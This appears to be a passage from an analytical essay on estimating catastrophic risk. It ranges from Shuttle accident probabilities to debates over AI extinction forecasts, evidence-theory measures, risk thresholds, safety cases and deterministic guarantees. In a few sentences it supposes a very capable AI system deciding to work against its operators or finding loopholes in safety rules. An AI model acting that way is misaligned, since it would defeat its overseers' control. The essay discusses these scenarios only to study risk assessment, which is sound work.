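Before the Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, NASA managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, described this thousandfold disagreement in his appendix to the commission's report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He noted that, by the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

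NASA lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68. The chance of losing at least two would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight had been right, and 39% if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been. Someone who had been 90% sure that the managers were right and 10% sure that the engineers were should still have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000, a hundred times the managers' estimate. The disagreement was evidence that one of the two arguments was badly wrong.

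*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) applied NASA's latest risk model, which included everything the agency had learned in 30 years, to the Shuttle as it was at earlier dates. According to Benjamin and colleagues, this method put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12, though a press report relayed in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) gave 1 in 9. The risk was about 1 in 10 by the time of the Challenger accident and 1 in 90 at the end of the programme. It barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then dropped after each disaster. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the fuel tank, more foam broke off and hit the Shuttle, which raised the total risk by about 80%.

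These figures also come from a risk model, and hindsight may have made them too high. If the risk were 1 in 10 per flight, the expected number of losses in the first 25 flights would be 2.5, and there was one. The chance of one loss or none would have been 27%, so the record is compatible with a risk of 1 in 10, but also with a much lower risk.

Benjamin and colleagues then removed what NASA had learned from its two accidents, to see what a thorough assessment could have found at the time. Just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what such an assessment would have calculated, which puts the assessment's figure at around 1 in 50. Careful use of existing knowledge would therefore have raised the managers' estimate from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 50, correcting a factor of 2,000 and leaving an error of about a factor of five. The problem was the managers' inputs,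 if they used any. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* notes that NASA's assessments of the Shuttle as a whole were qualitative, with numbers only for some subsystems.

The remaining factor of 5 came from pathways that analysts had underestimated, few of which were entirely unknown. Hot gas had long been eroding the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the designers had never expected it to. Each joint had a backup seal, but on Challenger the same gas burnt through both, so dependence mattered here too. On Columbia, lost in 2003, a piece of foam made a hole in the wing. In each accident, one part of the vehicle damaged another, which engineers tend to miss when they test the parts separately.

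### Totals that are too low, and totals that are too high

Missing pathways can only add to the risk, so even an accurate total for the listed ones is a lower bound. For example, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, pointed out that risk assessments of nuclear plants looked only at damage to the reactor core and ignored the used fuel in storage pools, which is also dangerous.

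Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the calculated risk to cover risks that the analysis missed or underestimated. They found that for new systems these risks ranged from about as large as the known ones to roughly ten times as large, and were often four or five times as large. The margin should be greatest where the technology is new, designers have scaled it up beyond their experience, and managers are in a hurry. By those criteria, advanced AI would qualify for their largest margin, which multiplies the calculated risk by ten.

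There are reasons not to rely on that factor of ten for AI. Most of the data come from rockets, and the researchers chose industries that had suffered accidents or near misses, which overrepresents those whose risk assessments were too optimistic. More fundamentally, they assume that the missing risk is proportional to the known risk. This is sensible if fixing known problems also fixes unknown ones, as better control-room instruments did after Three Mile Island. But suppose a developer reduces the listed risks of an AI system from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million by blocking each listed pathway separately. A tenfold margin would put the total risk at 1 in 100,000, even though the developer has done nothing about unlisted pathways and the second part of Ord and colleagues' formula would not change.

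An incomplete estimate is a lower bound only if the figures for the listed pathways are not too high, though people often treat any incomplete estimate as one. For example, a pathway with four steps, each with a true conditional probability of 10%, has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A cautious analyst who doubles the figure for each step gets 16 in 10,000. If missing pathways add another 4 in 10,000, the true total is about 5 in 10,000. The analyst's estimate is then about three times too high, even though it leaves out the pathways that account for most of the risk.

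Cautious inputs therefore raise the risk estimate while missing pathways lower it, and as Lewis and colleagues found, it can be impossible to tell which effect is larger. An analyst who wants a lower bound can avoid this problem by using the lowest defensible figure for every step, since any missing pathways would only add to the risk. An upper bound is much harder to get, because doubling the probability of every listed pathway doesn't account for the missing ones.

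## Whether to state one probability, and what decisions require

An analyst who knows that pathways may be missing and assumptions may be wrong can report one best figure or a range, or decline to give a number. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should disregard the published probabilities of human extinction from AI. Lohn wants analysts to report how much they don't know alongside any probability. The right choice depends partly on the decision, since a company choosing between two safeguards needs to know far less than a regulator certifying a system as safe.

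### The case for ignoring the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using forecasts of extinction from AI to justify policy, but not to companies using them or to forecasting as research. They argue that a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that this matters most when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models, which would disadvantage the people and companies who stand to benefit from open models. They say a forecaster can defend a probability to a sceptic only by citing past cases, a theory, or a record of good judgement, and they think all three fail for extinction from AI.

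Insurers predict a driver's accidents from those of similar drivers, and the answer might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they count as similar. For extinction from AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused would not help either, because the trend would probably imply a very low risk, but only for today's technology (titotal, *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*).

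The best reply is that an analyst who breaks a catastrophe into steps needs comparisons only for the individual steps, and some steps have them. The history of biological attacks, trials with novices and tests of safeguards are all evidence about the chance that AI helps somebody make a weapon. This reply is much weaker for loss of control, because nothing resembles the most important step, in which a very capable system decides whether to work against its operators.

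A good enough theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can extrapolate from records of thousands of small asteroid impacts to impacts far larger than any they have observed. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some researchers use the number of computations in a human brain to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, but this method depends on much shakier assumptions and doesn't address loss of control.

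A theory too weak to give a probability can still set an upper limit on one, as RAND's list of necessary conditions did, because an outcome can't be more likely than the least likely condition it requires. But someone has to estimate the probability of that condition, and Narayanan and Kapoor would ask what that estimate is based on.

The probability then has to come from judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less. A good forecasting record can't settle who is right. Few people would believe a forecast that aliens will land within a year, for example, even from someone with an excellent record on elections.

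Narayanan and Kapoor add that no scoring rule properly penalises people who overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, telling the two apart would take roughly 100 million forecasts using logarithmic scores, and a trillion using Brier scores. They conclude that this kind of overestimation is "simply empirically undetectable".

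That is too strong, because an evaluator can examine the forecasts of rare events separately instead of relying on the total score. About 2,000 of the second forecaster's 1% forecasts would probably be enough to expose the habit. But skill at predicting rare coups and earthquakes might not carry over to AI. The main objection is therefore the lack of comparable cases, and nobody has a full answer to it for loss of control.

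Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high, partly because people who find AI alarming are more likely to study it or take up forecasting. They set aside possible reasons for underestimates because, they argue, the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict freedom. In a comment on the essay, which was published in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Englander was happy with that but wanted the same policies to do good if the risk is high, too.

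### Declining to estimate

Carlsmith distrusted his own probability estimates but gave them anyway, because vague words hide disagreement and because someone who declines to estimate a risk still has to decide what to do about it.

Stating a probability can reveal a disagreement that a verbal label would hide. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. They tell the story in their essay to show that numbers communicate badly, but if Khan had said only that she was an optimist, nobody would have known how much her view differed from theirs.

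Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. Judged on money alone, it is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official wrote down a number. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may instead refuse because it shouldn't impose costs it can't justify. That principle is respectable, but it doesn't specify how bad a possible disaster would have to be to justify an exception.

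The example also shows that a decision may not require a precise probability. People who think the chance of disaster is 1% and people who think it is 10% should both buy the safeguard, even though their disagreement would matter a great deal in a forecasting tournament.

Another comment on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a problem that better forecasting would not solve. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, people would try to deflect it and might well succeed. A forecast that allows for this effort gives a lower probability of extinction, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody needs to prepare. A forecast of extinction from AI likewise includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. The commenter thought it hopeless to separate the risk from the prevention efforts for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of making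 a good product. That may be true of safety work as a whole, but an expert can still estimate the probability with and without a specific measure, such as screening orders of genetic material, and the decision about that measure depends on the difference.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn thinks a single probability combines information that policymakers should see separately. He proposes two measures from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them measures ignorance. For the die with three hidden faces, the Belief in a star is 1/6, the Plausibility is 4/6, and the gap of 3/6 represents the hidden faces.

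Unlike probabilities, the Beliefs in a claim and in its negation can add up to less than 100%, because evidence can be missing for both. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses a man of murder, the Belief in his guilt is 80%. The other 20% supports neither his guilt nor his innocence, because an unreliable witness may still accuse the right person. The Belief in his innocence is therefore zero, which makes the Plausibility of his guilt 100%.

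Lohn writes an expert's view as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

Probability = C / (C + N)

| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

An expert with the first set of numbers claims to know everything relevant, like someone drawing from a bag in which one ball in four is black. An expert with the second set knows almost nothing, and the little evidence available is three to one against a catastrophe. A government might respond to the first by preparing for the catastrophe and to the second by paying for research. The concerned group in the Forecasting Research Institute's study gave a median of 25%, and its members could have meant either set or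 something in between.

Lohn points out that the concerned group and the sceptics could have had the same Belief, although their estimates differed by a factor of 250. The sceptics' 0.1% could come from [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's 25% from [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree about the case for catastrophe and disagree only about how much is known against it. Lohn doubts this happened, because the concerned group cited specific reasons to expect a catastrophe. However, nobody asked the question that would settle it.

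The formula for probability is the weak part of the scheme because it leaves out ignorance. An analyst who splits the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes gets 49.9% for the second expert instead of 25%. If there is no evidence against a catastrophe, the formula gives a probability of 100% however weak the evidence for one is, as with [0.001, 0, 0.999]. The three numbers contain more information than a single probability, but anyone weighing costs against risks has to turn them back into a probability, which requires an assumption about the unknown part.

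### Combining experts who disagree

Suppose expert A is 15% certain that there will be a catastrophe and 85% certain that there won't, expert B is 20% and 80% certain, and neither assigns any weight to not knowing. Dempster's rule, the standard way to combine such views, starts by multiplying A's figures by B's.

| | B: catastrophe (0.2) | B: no catastrophe (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe (0.15) | 0.03 | 0.12 (conflict) |
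| A: no catastrophe (0.85) | 0.17 (conflict) | 0.68 |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, so the Belief in a catastrophe is 0.03 ÷ 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. If the experts had meant their 85% and 80% as ignorance instead of belief that there will be no catastrophe, both rules would give a Belief of 32% and a Plausibility of 100%. So an analyst can't combine "15%" and "20%" without knowing what the experts meant by the remainder.

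Estimates of 15% and 20% combine to give 4.2% if the experts have independent evidence and both started from even odds, because each has then found separate reasons to think a catastrophe unlikely. If they both started from 10% instead, and separate evidence moved one up to 15% and the other up to 20%, each has found a reason for *more* concern, and the combined probability is 28%. If they read the same articles and interpreted them differently, neither has evidence the other lacks, and taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 17%. Lohn recommends this last method, called logarithmic pooling, for experts who share their evidence. That probably includes most people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe, since there is so little evidence available.

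Dempster's rule can also go badly wrong, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed with an example about two doctors. *Zadeh Example*, a guide to a statistics package, works through it. One doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a 1% chance to a brain tumour. The other is 99% sure that the patient has concussion and also gives a 1% chance to a tumour. A tumour is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The remaining 0.9999 belongs to pairs of diagnoses that contradict each other. Dempster's rule discards those pairs, rescales the 0.0001 to 1 and concludes that the patient certainly has a brain tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely.

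The doctors are partly at fault because each gave the other's diagnosis no chance. If each had kept 1% for ignorance and been 98% sure of their main diagnosis, Dempster's rule would have given 49% to meningitis, 49% to concussion and 1.5% to a tumour. That answer is sensible, but it is worrying that a change of one percentage point can matter so much. Yager's rule gives the tumour a Belief of only 0.01% in the original example and counts nearly everything else as ignorance, which is safer but gives the patient little guidance. When two experts contradict each other this completely, it is probably better to find out why than to look for a rule that combines their opinions.

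Lohn accepts that the rules can disagree and produce strange results. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility still attempt to "quantify the unknowable", and that experts have had less practice with them than with probability. His practical advice is modest and doesn't depend on the mathematics. He suggests that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and that it won't.

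### Intervals and bands

Analysts can express ignorance more simply by giving a lowest and a highest probability. If a pathway has three steps, each with a conditional probability between 1% and 10%, multiplying the lowest values gives 1 in a million and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 1,000. Unlike Monte Carlo sampling, this calculation doesn't require the analyst to say which values in the range are more likely. Lohn objects to probability distributions because they impose a shape the evidence rarely justifies.

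Analysts can also give an interval without assuming that failures are independent. For the developer whose three safeguards shared an activity log, an analyst who knew only that each safeguard fails 1 time in 100 could say that the chance of all three failing together is between zero and 1 in 100. This is a much weaker claim than the 1 in a million that assuming independence would give, but the interval contains the correct figure of about 1 in 2,000.

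Wisakanto and colleagues cite such interval methods as a precedent for their likelihood bands. Fixed bands make different assessments easier to compare. Under the framework, assessors who choose very different bands compare their assumptions and revise their estimates. The team then records the highest remaining estimate to avoid understating the risk.

Fixed probability bands can separate similar estimates and group very different ones. With a boundary at 1 in 1,000, estimates of 1 in 900 and 1 in 1,100 fall into different bands, while 1 in 1,100 and 1 in 9,000 fall into the same one. A safeguard that halves a risk may also leave it in the same band, so the improvement doesn't show. Multiplying probabilities increases the uncertainty further. If three probabilities are each known only to within a factor of ten, their product is known only to within a factor of a thousand.

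A range that wide can still be enough to make a decision. The $10 billion safeguard was worth buying if the chance of disaster was above 0.2%. An interval from 0.5% to 10% would therefore support buying it, and one from 0.001% to 0.1% would support not buying it. An interval from 0.01% to 10% supports neither choice, and whoever decides should know that. A single figure of 1%, taken from within that last interval, would have looked like a clear reason to buy.

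### What different decisions need

| Decision | What the analyst has to establish |
|---|---|
| Which of two equally expensive safeguards to buy | Which one reduces the risk more |
| Whether to buy a safeguard at all | Whether the risk is above the level at which the safeguard pays for itself |
| Whether to stop a release | A lower bound above the acceptable limit |
| Whether to certify a system as safe | An upper bound below the acceptable limit |
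| How large an emergency reserve to keep | How bad the worst outcomes would be |

Ranking safety measures requires the least information. Suppose the annual chance of a biological attack is somewhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000, screening genetic orders would prevent 60% of attacks, and restricting an AI system's answers would prevent 20%. Screening is three times as effective whatever the true probability is, because the same probability multiplies both percentages. The ranking would change only if the 60% or the 20% were badly wrong. But the ranking cannot show whether either measure is worth its cost, because that depends on the probability of an attack.

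Certifying a system needs the most, because an upper bound has to cover the pathways that nobody listed.

To plan for losses, banks often use Value-at-Risk, the loss they expect not to exceed on, say, 99% of days. Touzet and colleagues note that it doesn't measure how large the losses are on the other 1%. A second measure, Conditional Value-at-Risk, averages the losses beyond that point. In the three invented scenarios, the first of which was a 10% chance of 10 deaths, the 95% Value-at-Risk is 10 deaths and the 99% figure is 1,000. A government that planned around the 95% figure would therefore prepare for an accident that kills 10 people. The average over the worst 1% of outcomes is about a million deaths, nearly all of them from the scenario with a probability of 0.1%.

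### Thresholds in law and industry

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which some action is required. Aviation has a precise one, the American limit of one failure in a billion flight hours. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, people from AI companies, governments and the nuclear and aviation industries discussed whether AI could have a similar threshold. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants saw two main obstacles: there is little data on past incidents, and people can use general-purpose systems for almost anything. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

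The aviation standard wouldn't apply directly to AI even with better data. An hour of flight is a natural unit of exposure because each hour is much like another, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Under a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion queries, a system that answers a billion queries a day could fail catastrophically every day and still meet the limit.

Existing rules for AI mostly specify the severity of the harm or the duty to assess it, and leave out the acceptable probability.

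| Standard | Severity | Acceptable probability |
|---|---|---|
| American aviation rule | Failure that prevents safe flight and landing | Less than 1 in a billion per flight hour |
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks | No number |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage | No number |
| Company risk reports | Varies | A word, such as "low" |

The EU's Code of Practice, which supplements its AI Act, asks signatories that develop the most advanced AI to model and estimate systemic risks. Jackson and colleagues point out that it calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and that nobody agrees on which methods qualify. A developer could satisfy the wording with a network like SaferAI's or with a much less careful method.

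California's law is more definite about harm. As Jackson and colleagues summarise it, a catastrophic risk is one that could plausibly contribute to an event causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and developers have to assess such risks and publish their assessments and precautions. The definition makes clear which outcomes to study, but it uses "plausibly" in place of a probability, and two developers could read that word very differently. It also puts an event with 1,000 deaths in the same category as one with ten million. The Berkeley group's proposed network for cyber risk is an attempt to supply the missing probability by estimating how likely a threshold is to be crossed.

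Companies often describe likelihood in words in their own reports. In 2026, for example, Anthropic went from "very low" to "low". This wording is useful because it shows the direction of the change without implying more precision than the evidence supports. But it doesn't show the size of the change, and the risk could have doubled or grown a hundredfold. Readers also can't compare one company's "low" with another's, or multiply "low" by the number of people at risk. A company could fix much of this without claiming to know an exact figure by publishing the range of probabilities that each word covers. "Low" might mean between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year, for instance. Critics who thought the true figure was 1 in 50 could then say so and ask for the evidence.

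Deciding how much risk is acceptable requires a value judgement, even when the risk is expressed as a number. Participants at the Paris summit warned that a numerical threshold can conceal that judgement. Setting a limit of 1 in 10,000, for example, requires deciding whose lives to expose to that risk and what benefit would justify it.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A developer's main claim might be that releasing a system would add less than 1 in 100,000 to the annual chance of an engineered epidemic. The smaller claims might be that the system gives novices little useful help, that its safeguards block most requests for such help, that the system is unlikely to be stolen, and that staff would notice misuse in time to stop it.

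According to Jackson and colleagues, a risk model can supply the evidence for a safety case: the pathways to harm, their probabilities and the severity of the harm. The safety case organises this evidence to support a decision on whether to release the system. Touzet and colleagues stress that a safety case cannot replace the risk model, because its purpose is to argue for a conclusion rather than to find every way the system might cause harm. In the example, the developer could make a safety case without asking whether the system helps experts more than novices.

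A safety case needs strong evidence. If its main claim depends on ten smaller claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 90%. Ord and colleagues' warning about flawed arguments applies to the remaining 10%. If the risk would be 1 in 1,000 when the argument fails, the overall probability of the epidemic is just over 1 in 10,000, about ten times the limit the developer claimed to meet.

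Touzet and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which developers estimate the harm a system could cause and regulators compare the estimate with a limit set in advance. This approach can use the same risk model as a safety case, and differs mainly in who judges the result. In a safety case, the developer argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. A preset limit leaves less room for argument, but somebody has to choose it first. In both cases an outsider needs to check the numbers, since the developer usually wants to release the system.

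### Guarantees for the worst outcomes

Some safety rules don't use probabilities. An aircraft must be able to climb safely if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. A nuclear operator must show that the reactor would survive a sudden loss of coolant combined with the worst single failure of a safety system. In this approach, called deterministic analysis, engineers choose a set of severe accidents, make pessimistic assumptions about each, and check whether the design passes.

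The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which exists to keep submarines watertight, certifies a submarine only on evidence that someone can verify, such as measurements and tests of the hull. It doesn't accept probabilistic risk assessments, because nobody can verify them. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about forecasts of extinction, but they conclude that governments shouldn't restrict AI without better evidence, whereas the Navy won't let a submarine go to sea without it. Distrust of probabilities can therefore support either restricting AI or leaving it unrestricted, depending on which side has to prove its case.

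Touzet and colleagues found some deterministic rules in all five industries they examined, including cybersecurity and finance. They propose the same mixture for AI, with probabilities for most risks and deterministic guarantees for the worst. They argue that the probability of some harms "must be zero".

Touzet and colleagues admit that nobody can yet give such a guarantee for today's AI systems. Engineers can't check a neural network part by part. Nobody can list every severe accident that a system with so many uses could cause, and a capable system may find a way around a rule that seemed to have no loopholes. Some of the worst outcomes, such as permanent loss of control, are also impossible to test directly. They therefore want much more research into AI systems that can be proved safe.

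Even then, claiming a probability of zero would go too far. A deterministic analysis shows only that a design survives the listed accidents under the stated assumptions. Touzet and colleagues themselves say that this kind of analysis had struggled to predict the combination of equipment failures and human errors that occurred at Three Mile Island. A mathematical proof about an AI system would have the same limitation, because it could cover only the behaviour and surroundings that its authors had described.

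The strongest guarantees available now come from an AI system's surroundings. For example, a hospital could connect a diagnostic system to its patient records through hardware that carries data in only one direction. The system could then read the records but not change them through that connection, however it behaved, and an engineer could confirm this without understanding the AI. The system could still give a doctor bad advice, though. Advice is most of what a general-purpose system consulted by millions of people produces, and no hardware can separate the harmful advice from the rest.
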